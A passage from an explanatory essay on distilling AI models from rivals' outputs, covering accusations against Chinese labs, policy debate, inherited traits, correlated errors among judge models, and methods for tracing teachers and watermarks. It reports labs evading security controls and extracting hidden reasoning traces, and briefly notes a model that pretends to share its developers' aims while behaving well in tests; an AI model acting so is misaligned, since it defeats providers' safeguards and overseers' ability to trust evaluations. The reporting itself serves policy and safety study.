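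It can also be hard to say whether a model is distilled from a rival's. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce examples, then trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model converts a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the resulting text. GPT contributed to the first step, but almost everything the final model learned came from the documents. A rule against any use of a rival's outputs would cover both this model and a close copy of GPT.

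A practice isn't right just because it is common, but enforcement looks selective if the labs tolerated it among American start-ups for years and objected only when Chinese competitors did it on a large scale. The accusers answer that the Chinese cases involve more than distillation. Ryan Fedasiuk, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argues that the wrong is systematic fraud. He notes that breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, whereas invented identities and organised evasion of security controls can fall under criminal laws on computer misuse and wire fraud. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that the three agencies likewise call distillation a legitimate technique and object to the misuse of accounts and the efforts to get round controls.

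Lambert agrees with much of this argument about fraud. He would call what the accused labs did "jailbreaking or abuse", and he says nobody should be able to extract reasoning traces that a developer meant to hide. But the argument does not explain why training on a rival's answers should be wrong when the customer pays, gives a real name and breaks only the clause about competing models.

Some of the deception follows from the limits on access, because a Chinese lab that cannot buy access to Claude openly has a motive to disguise itself. That doesn't excuse stolen cards. Permission to distil would not end the deception by itself, because the lab would still have no lawful way to open an account. Thompson's proposal, in its minimum form, would not change that.

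### Open models and competition

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues that American labs should practise distillation too because it benefits open models and competition, TechCrunch reported in September 2026. A company that uses an open-weight model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to its own work, without paying the developer for each answer. Many companies already rely on Chinese models. According to figures cited by Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. If those models are better partly because they were trained on outputs from Claude and GPT, American businesses are already benefiting from unauthorised distillation.

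The current rules also put American developers at a disadvantage. An American developer that breaks the terms can expect a lawsuit or a closed account, while the terms are much harder to enforce against a Chinese lab. Willison sees Thompson's proposal partly as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

The best reply to Tan is that companies might not fund the research behind the next teacher model if rivals can copy the results cheaply, a loss to weigh against what users save today. An article in Just Security argues that labs which extract capabilities without bearing the computing, engineering and safety costs behind them erode the economic basis of American leadership in AI. The size of the loss depends on how much capability distillation actually transfers, which is disputed. American labs kept releasing stronger models throughout the period of the alleged campaigns,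 so distillation has not destroyed their incentive to invest, though it may have weakened it.

The investor Kevin Xu has suggested that distillation may even benefit the leading labs. According to Lambert, Xu's idea is that Chinese companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and that cutting them off could make them stronger competitors in the long run. This is an argument against a crackdown, but it fits badly with Tan's advice, because if distillation keeps Chinese labs in second place, it could do the same to American ones.

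Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report by The Information that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, forbade its researchers in 2023 to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese labs have since overtaken ByteDance's models. Anthropic has not named ByteDance, Baidu or Tencent, so Stan overstates the case in calling ByteDance the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic had not accused. ByteDance was also absent from Anthropic's September report and from the agencies' advisory.

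ByteDance had not always abstained. In December 2023 The Verge reported that the company had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended its account. Depending on when in 2023 Zhang imposed the ban, it may have been as much a response to such trouble as a matter of principle. ByteDance has since fallen behind its rivals, which fits the view that distillation gives an advantage but could have other causes. Abstaining has not yet brought the company the lead one might expect from Xu's reasoning, although three years may be too short a test.

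Just Security's case for government action rests mainly on keeping advanced capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. This security argument would hold even if the labs had no better claim to their outputs than newspapers have to their articles, so it doesn't answer Klaassen. It partly answers Tan, because a hostile military can download an open model as easily as a start-up can.

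But the danger comes from the capability, however the lab obtained it. A Chinese lab that built an equally strong model unaided would pose the same threat. Security concerns also do little to justify stopping one American lab from distilling another's model for its own closed product. They justify rules aimed at distillation only to the extent that distillation gets dangerous capabilities to an adversary sooner or produces copies with weaker safeguards.

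### Who would gain from a ban

Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are using regulation to protect themselves. He points out that Anthropic would be much safer commercially if the government banned the models of the Chinese companies it accuses. By May, he was describing an executive order, a bill that had passed a congressional committee, and congressional scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models. According to Stan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese firms could face financial sanctions and a trade blacklist.

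Lambert fears that such measures will add up to a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Academics and small companies would lose the most, because they cannot afford to build their own models. He estimates that American developers would need at least six months to produce widely adopted replacements. He also thinks a ban would do little for safety, because anyone with bad intentions could still get the models abroad.

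Lambert says that Anthropic is in effect asking for this ban. Anthropic denies it, saying that it never advocated banning open-weight models, as *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports. A company can ask for action against fraudulent accounts without asking for a ban on whatever those accounts helped to produce. But a sanction such as a blacklist could cut American users off from a company's models even if its supporters did not intend a ban.

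Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't prove that the company is wrong, and its critics have interests too. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models, and academics, including Artzi, depend on open models for research. Tan's firm and Sequoia invest in companies that could benefit from cheap models.

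The defenders also disagree about whether labs can prevent distillation themselves. Lambert argues that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as the company says, it should be able to secure its own API. Thompson considers distillation nearly impossible to stop, because it consists of asking a model questions and keeping the answers. Thompson is closer to the truth about ordinary answers, since a lab can hide reasoning traces and close suspicious accounts but has to show customers the answers they paid for. Lambert's argument is stronger for truly dangerous capabilities, which he says a lab should not offer through a public API at all.

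Many companies take a narrower position. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026 that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. It asks for targeted legal and commercial remedies and opposes sweeping restrictions on distillation. OpenAI signed later, according to Willison. It had accused DeepSeek of free-riding at least five months earlier, so a lab can object to the distillation of its own models and still support open ones.

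Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee similar advice in April. She warned that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor for misuse. It is much harder to accuse these measures of protecting incumbents than a ban on Chinese models, because they leave open models on the market. They still burden honest customers, who may face more identity checks and closer monitoring of what they ask.

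## The case for treating inherited traits as the main risk

Some AI safety researchers are more concerned about the traits a student model inherits than about permission, which is the central question for both sides of the argument over theft. Along with the skill it is being taught, the student may acquire tendencies that neither lab chose and that nobody would notice by reading the training data. This could happen whether the lab took the data without permission, licensed it or generated it with its own model.

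### The argument

The reasoning has four premises:

1. A student acquires some of its teacher's traits as well as its skill.
2. The teacher's developer did not choose all of those traits and may not know about some of them.
3. A lab cannot reliably find or remove these traits by reading and filtering the teacher's answers.
4. Permission from the teacher's owner does not change what the student learns.

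If all four are true, a lab cannot show that its student model is safe just by cleaning the data or buying a licence. It also needs to know which model wrote the data and how that model behaves.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Imprinting* (2026), students of harm-avoiding teachers became more cautious and students of harm-accepting teachers became less cautious, although the effect was weaker with one of the two teacher families. *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, a set of experiments posted on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the second premise. Google's Gemma model tends to express negative emotion, which Google presumably did not intend, and a Qwen model distilled from it became "depressive" too. A stricter filter flagged 977 more of the training answers, nearly all borderline, but the Qwen model still picked up the negative emotion from the answers that remained.

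The third premise is less secure for rival labs. It rests largely on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either by reading it or by having language models classify it. But the effect failed when the teacher and student had different base models, as rival labs' models usually do. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also challenges how general the effect is. The most worrying evidence therefore applies mainly to labs distilling their own models, which nobody proposes to forbid. In the Gemma case, emotion did pass from one company's model to another's, but it was at least partly visible in the answers, so a better filter might have caught more of it.

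The fourth premise is true, but permission can affect what a lab can find out. A licensed customer can ask the teacher's owner which version it is using and what problems the owner has found. A lab that buys answers through a reseller may not be sure which model wrote them.

Mistakes may pass between models more readily than good behaviour. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately transferred the teacher's mistakes, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher. A likely reason is that a student can learn correct answers from its other training data, but can pick up the teacher's particular mistakes only from the teacher.

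### What labs would have to record and test

Dong and colleagues want labs to record which model generated their data and under what conditions, and to test the student model for unwanted traits after training it on as much of that data as they intend to use. The conditions matter because *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the model and the prompts used to generate the data affected which traits passed to the student. Records should therefore include the model's version and the instructions it received, because a name like "Claude" or "GPT" alone would be of limited use.

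Testing the teacher is harder. Cloud and colleagues call for tests that go deeper than behaviour, because a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may behave well during tests. One option is to monitor a model's internal mechanisms, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the published version of the study. A lab can't monitor the internals of a rival's closed model, but it can question the model through the API and examine the internals of its own student.

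Labs that distil a rival's model without permission also have a reason not to record where their training data came from, because the rival could use that record in a lawsuit as evidence that they broke its terms. Harsher penalties would strengthen that reason.

### Shared errors

The other part of the case is that if many labs train their models on the outputs of a few teacher models, their models may share the teachers' mistakes. One model would then be a poor check on another, which matters because labs increasingly use models to grade and supervise other models.

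Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would agree about 65% of the time, with 64% on the right answer and a little over 1% on the same wrong one.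 If these two agree 80% of the time, their score is about 0.42, compared with zero for unrelated models.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that when a weaker model labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

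The study compared models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting the result. This excludes pairs in which a company distilled a small model from its own large one, but not pairs in which one company trained its model on another's answers, which is the case at issue here. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of unauthorised distillation from those of shared web data or similar training methods.

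Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

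On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers allowed for these factors. The researchers could not estimate the effect of distillation because they had no data on which models had learned from which. Such data would be useful for understanding why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Shared web text is unlikely to explain agreement that close, but the answers alone are not enough to tell whether the models shared weights or training data, or whether someone recorded the results incorrectly.

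Shared errors also weaken panels of judge models. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which made its nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21, so their ten judges were worth about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, someone who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better without the evidence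 to support it.

These results make a panel's agreement less reassuring, but they do not show why the judges agree. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges sometimes disagreed with the human label on the same item, possibly because some items are harder than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made some of the same errors, but could not determine whether the cause was training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

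### Similar answers to open questions

Models also resemble one another when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used another model to convert every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. For each pair of models, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Asked to advertise iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

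DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 overall with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model, and OpenAI's and Qwen's models tended to score highly with other companies' models. The high score with GPT-4o may therefore not be evidence of distillation. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination from machine-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

The similarity figures are also less striking than they look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined answers from 43 of the original models. Two answers to the same request typically had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs scored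 above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Each of 105 models was asked to name something in 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and when the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 20 categories with comparable data from American students, the most common answer averaged 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first responses. This is stronger evidence that models are unusually alike, although the students took part around 2004 and listed several examples each. It has less bearing on whether models can check each other's work, because answers such as "oak" aren't mistakes that another model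 would need to catch.

### Where the sameness comes from

Some of the similarity between models seems to exist before a lab trains its model on example answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they tested. The model still developed favourite comparisons for four of the five topics. When they added one metaphor written by Claude, which compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference the base model already has, but not introduce one.

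That conclusion is too strong for large-scale distillation. In the same study, the model did learn an implausible metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times, and a distilled student may see the same habit in thousands of answers. The base model could also have picked up some of its preferences from chatbot answers on the web.

Parikh tested models saved at successive stages of training. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most common across all the models 23% of the time as a base model and 54% of the time after the first round of fine-tuning. Its developer, Ai2, uses other labs' models as teachers, so those models' answers may have contributed to the increase. But the base model already ranked the common answer above the main alternatives in 68% of the categories, and fine-tuning did not increase that share. Part of the increase also came from the model learning to answer questions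 at all.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that different models' answers were nearly as close in meaning as repeated answers from one model, but much further apart in wording. Direct copying should bring the wording closer too, which suggests that copying is not the main cause of the similarity, although later training can change a model's style.

To test directly whether distillation causes shared errors, researchers would train one copy of a base model on a rival's answers and another on human answers to the same prompts, then compare how many errors each shared with the rival. None of these studies did this. They show that models from different companies are not independent, but not how much of this is due to distillation. If shared web data and similar methods explain most of it, stopping distillation would do little to make models better checks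 on one another. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track how often models make the same errors, which would help developers choose a checker that makes different errors from the model it checks.

### Whether good traits can spread too

Distillation could also spread good traits. A lab that spends little on safety might get a more careful model by copying a careful one. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought an aligned teacher (one that behaves as its developers intend) was "pretty unlikely" to produce a misaligned student.

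Carefulness can pass from teacher to student, but the evidence is mixed, so a lab cannot assume that it has. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher protected private information better than ordinary instruction-trained models. In one test that pushed them to reveal it, they did so 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But they gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more often, 10.5% of the time compared with 4.9%. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that students fell short of teachers with stronger safety training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals passed to students, and other work suggesting that training on an aligned teacher's answers may make a student less safe.

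Some traits are better shared by every model. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, so it is better if every model refuses. But when one model checks another, it is more useful if their weaknesses differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where AI assistants seem to standardise coding style but not the overall approach. Such uniformity may be harmless unless it leaves everyone with the same blind spot.

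In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one hiring algorithm by many employers. Critics fear that this would shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be hired whether or not employers share an algorithm. Kim and colleagues' simulations support both sides. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, fewer than 1% would have been left out. But when each firm had one post to fill, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

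Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining independent judgments. They also argue that it can make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine. Distillation could offer a similar advantage, because testers who find a fault in a widely copied teacher know what to look for in its students. But they need to know which models learned from that teacher, and labs that distil in secret are unlikely to tell them.

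## Style and claimed identity, and what a resemblance proves

A model's style and the name it gives for its maker are the easiest traits to observe. Both can pass from teacher to student, and people often cite them as evidence that one lab copied another. But a model can also acquire them without its developer using the rival's model, so a resemblance needs careful testing before it supports an accusation.

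### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

After Alpaca and Vicuna, many developers believed that cheap copies had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. They built their main dataset without querying ChatGPT, from answers already on the web: about 50,000 conversations from a sharing site, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels.

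About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After training on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
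| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Answers factual questions correctly (13B model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In the first two rows, the last column shows how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt match, which is about the best a perfect copy could do. The copies learned almost all of ChatGPT's habits with lists and tone, but their factual accuracy fell. When asked about a method in reinforcement learning, one copy produced ChatGPT's usual overview, list and closing summary, but almost everything in the answer was wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

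Factual accuracy did improve when the training targeted it. Training the 13B model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, which ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, raised its score from 20% to 27%. The study therefore shows that a broad sample of conversations conveys style much more readily than facts, at least to the weak base models of 2023, but it doesn't show that knowledge cannot pass to a student model.

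### How recognisable a model's style is

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000. The classifier identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier after each change. Shuffling the words of every answer left accuracy at 88.9%, so word choice alone is usually enough to identify the model. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". When the researchers blanked out the words and kept only the formatting, such as bold text, headings and lists, accuracy was still 73.1%. It was above 91% after another model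 paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese. A lab that rewords a rival's answers before training on them may therefore still pass some of the rival model's habits to its own model, including its choice of content.

Student models inherit these habits. After Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier could tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5% (chance is 50%). They also trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell those copies apart 98.9% of the time.

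Such a classifier can detect a resemblance between two models' answers, but the resemblance doesn't show which model came first, or whether both learned from something else. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Elon Musk later testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology, which gives that result some support, although he did not say which models were involved. But the classifier had to choose one of five models and could not answer "none of these". When the researchers left out ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of machine-written text. The ChatGPT version in the test was older than Phi-4, so it cannot have learned from Phi-4.

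### Models that name the wrong maker

A chatbot can reliably name its maker only if its training or its instructions supply the answer. Otherwise it writes whatever name seems most likely, which may be a rival's.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, January 2025) tested eight models with adversarial questions about their origins, which a program kept refining. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Of Qwen-Max's suspicious answers, 32% concerned Claude. In some, it declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. The Qwen-Max version tested dated from September 2024, so if it did learn directly from Claude, it did so about a year before the earliest date the US agencies give for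 Alibaba's distillation.

Models from labs outside China also misidentify their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, including models from Ai2 in the US, Mistral in France, and ByteDance and StepFun in China. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (August 2026) found that models claiming another company's identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

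For Ai2, distillation is a good explanation, since Nathan Lambert has said that its Olmo models learned partly from closed models. The German company TNG had a model that named DeepSeek, which is close to the truth, because TNG builds on DeepSeek's open models. In other cases there are several competing explanations:

- **Web text.** Pages copied from ChatGPT or Claude contain sentences in which the model introduces itself. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it used to train R1's base model included many answers from OpenAI's models.
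- **Public datasets.** A developer may fine-tune on conversations that other people collected, as Gudibande and colleagues did.
- **The question itself.** Some adversarial prompts invite role-play or mention another model. DeepSeek-V3 falsely claimed a known identity in 25% of trials, but the figure fell to 7% when Lee and colleagues counted only answers with an identifying name that the prompt had not supplied.
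- **Invention.** Asked who had developed "PersonGPT", a product the researchers regarded as fictitious, Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer.
- **Relayed requests.** If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, a "DeepSeek" or "Kimi" model that calls itself Claude may simply be Claude. Testers can rule this out by running downloaded weights themselves.

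Lee and colleagues' data suggest that web text is a major source of false identity claims. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, before any chat training, claimed a false identity in 28.8% of trials, compared with 8.2% for the chat version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 20.8% and 0.1%. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that base models learn about chatbots from the web, and developers later teach them their own names.

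The same training makes a correct name poor evidence that a model did not learn from a rival's output. According to Lee and colleagues, Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's output. Most of Phi-4's answers still named Microsoft, alone or in collaboration with OpenAI, so the researchers did not count them as false claims. A lab can also delete a rival's name from its training data. But Dong and colleagues found that traits can pass through data that never mentions them, so deleting the name may not remove every trace of the rival.

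Models are especially unreliable when they have to enter their name in a form. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examined 16,925 declarations by AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and found that 7,854 named a model other than the one in use. Of the ten most common false names, six belonged to models no longer offered and two were placeholders. Distillation is unlikely to explain why nearly half of the declarations were wrong. The agents probably entered any name that looked acceptable.

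### Measuring how similar two models are

A direct test gives the suspect model and its alleged teacher the same prompts and measures how similar their answers are. Lee and colleagues compared several models' answers with those of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using a judge model to score each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity in style, logic and content. The average scores were 4.24 for an older GPT-4o, 4.17 for Qwen-Max, 4.10 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.74 for Claude and 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B.

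Distillation raises this score. A small Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on their evaluation data scored 3.55 on one set of prompts after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three. But other things raise it too. On mathematics problems, Phi-4 and a large Qwen model were closer to the reference than the older GPT-4o was. A correct solution often has only a few natural forms, so capable models tend to write similar ones.

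The results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. On the same mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, level with OpenAI's own o1-mini. The small models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.2 to 3.8 against R1, so they resembled R1 much less than R1 resembled the model it allegedly copied. The score therefore can't be read as a degree of distillation. The distilled models' smaller size may explain the gap, but that would mean the score partly measures ability.

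### Tracing the teacher

Researchers who already know that a model is a student can try to pick its teacher from a list. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the answers of five open models in turn. Similarity between answers barely helped identify the teacher, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the teacher model for which the student's text was most predictable didn't help either.

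Grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced words with their parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and recorded which common four-word patterns appeared in each text. With these patterns, a simple classifier chose the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. But the classifier always picks one of the candidate teachers, even if the real teacher is not among them.

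The main advance since then has been to compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself, as Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the results.

1. Choose an earlier model from the suspect's family that probably did not learn from the alleged teacher.
2. Collect answers to public prompts from every candidate teacher.
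3. Measure how predictable the suspect and the earlier model find each answer.
4. Rank the teachers by how much more predictable their answers have become.

For an answer $y$, the score is

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token under the earlier model and the suspect. As in training, a lower loss means that the model gives the text a higher probability. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the loss on one teacher's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 between the two versions, while the loss on another's falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The suspect still finds the second teacher's text easier to predict, but the first teacher scores higher, 0.30 to 0.05. The comparison removes the advantage of a teacher whose text is easy for any model to predict.

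In controlled tests with 19 students, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the earlier model, the same measure of predictability never identified two of the three teachers. As few as 32 training examples left a recognisable signal. From ten candidates, the method also identified R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released students.

Deciding whether any of the candidates taught the suspect is harder, because the tester must set a threshold for how far the top candidate has to lead. With thresholds set on other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, and it had no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. With a teacher that had played no part in setting the threshold, it identified the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. It detected only one of seven students of a Llama model that does not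 write reasoning traces. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and kept only its final answers, the method no longer identified R1 at all. This seriously limits its use in disputes over Claude and GPT, whose owners usually hide their models' full reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on disputed models. When they used the QwQ version from before R1's release as the reference, the method ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. The dates fit, and the reference is a good one. The results for R1 itself are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 and an early QwQ model both ranked near the top as possible teachers, but the reference was a much smaller DeepSeek model, and in the controlled tests an unsuitable reference could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

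A separate check looked for o1's frequent use of unusual characters. R1 scored 0.94, about 13 times higher than any student known to have learned from o1 (0.06 to 0.07). That gap may reflect the poor reference as much as o1's influence. The method also ranked R1 and QwQ as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, for which no suitable reference exists. Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they do not support definite conclusions.

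A possible refinement is to train some comparison models with the teacher's answers and others without them, then see which group the suspect resembles. The two groups separated completely in *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study. But an outsider would struggle to do this for a large commercial model, because the comparison models should differ from the suspect only in whether they learned from the teacher.

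### Watermarks that survive in a student

A teacher's owner can make its text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose tokens from that list. The list changes at each step and looks random to anyone without the key. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are on the green list, and the share is higher in watermarked text.

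A student trained on such text learns some of these preferences, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed. To test a suspect, the owner prompts it, counts the green tokens in its answers and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least that high if the suspect had not trained on watermarked text. The power of the test depends on what the owner can see:

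| The owner has | Result |
|---|---|
| The suspect's weights and the answers it trained on | p below $10^{-30}$ when 1% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked |
| The suspect's text and the answers it trained on | p below $10^{-10}$ at 1% |
| The suspect's weights only | p below $10^{-5}$ at 5% |
| The suspect's text only | Needs about 10% for p below $10^{-5}$ |

The test can wrongly flag a model if the tester counts repeated phrases, or phrases that the model copied from a watermarked prompt. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these, the text-only test gave models that had never been trained on watermarked data an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. A student model's developer can weaken the signal by training the model further on human text. In one experiment, this raised the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.

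Counting tokens works poorly if the green list depends on several preceding tokens, because the student seldom encounters the same sequence twice. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a small separate model. They calculate how its weights would need to change to make the suspect's answers more likely, and do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under many decoy keys. After removing the changes that ordinary models' answers also produce, they check whether the real key is the best match. With 999 decoys, an innocent model would match the real key best about once in 1,000 tests.

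At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. The students were small models trained on mathematical reasoning, and further training on clean text made them harder to detect from their answers.

According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. This may help in future disputes, but not with earlier models, including those at issue in Anthropic's February accusations. A watermark also doesn't show how a lab obtained the text. A student model would carry the same signal if its developer had bought Claude's answers from a data vendor or downloaded them from the web.

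### From a telltale sign to a probability

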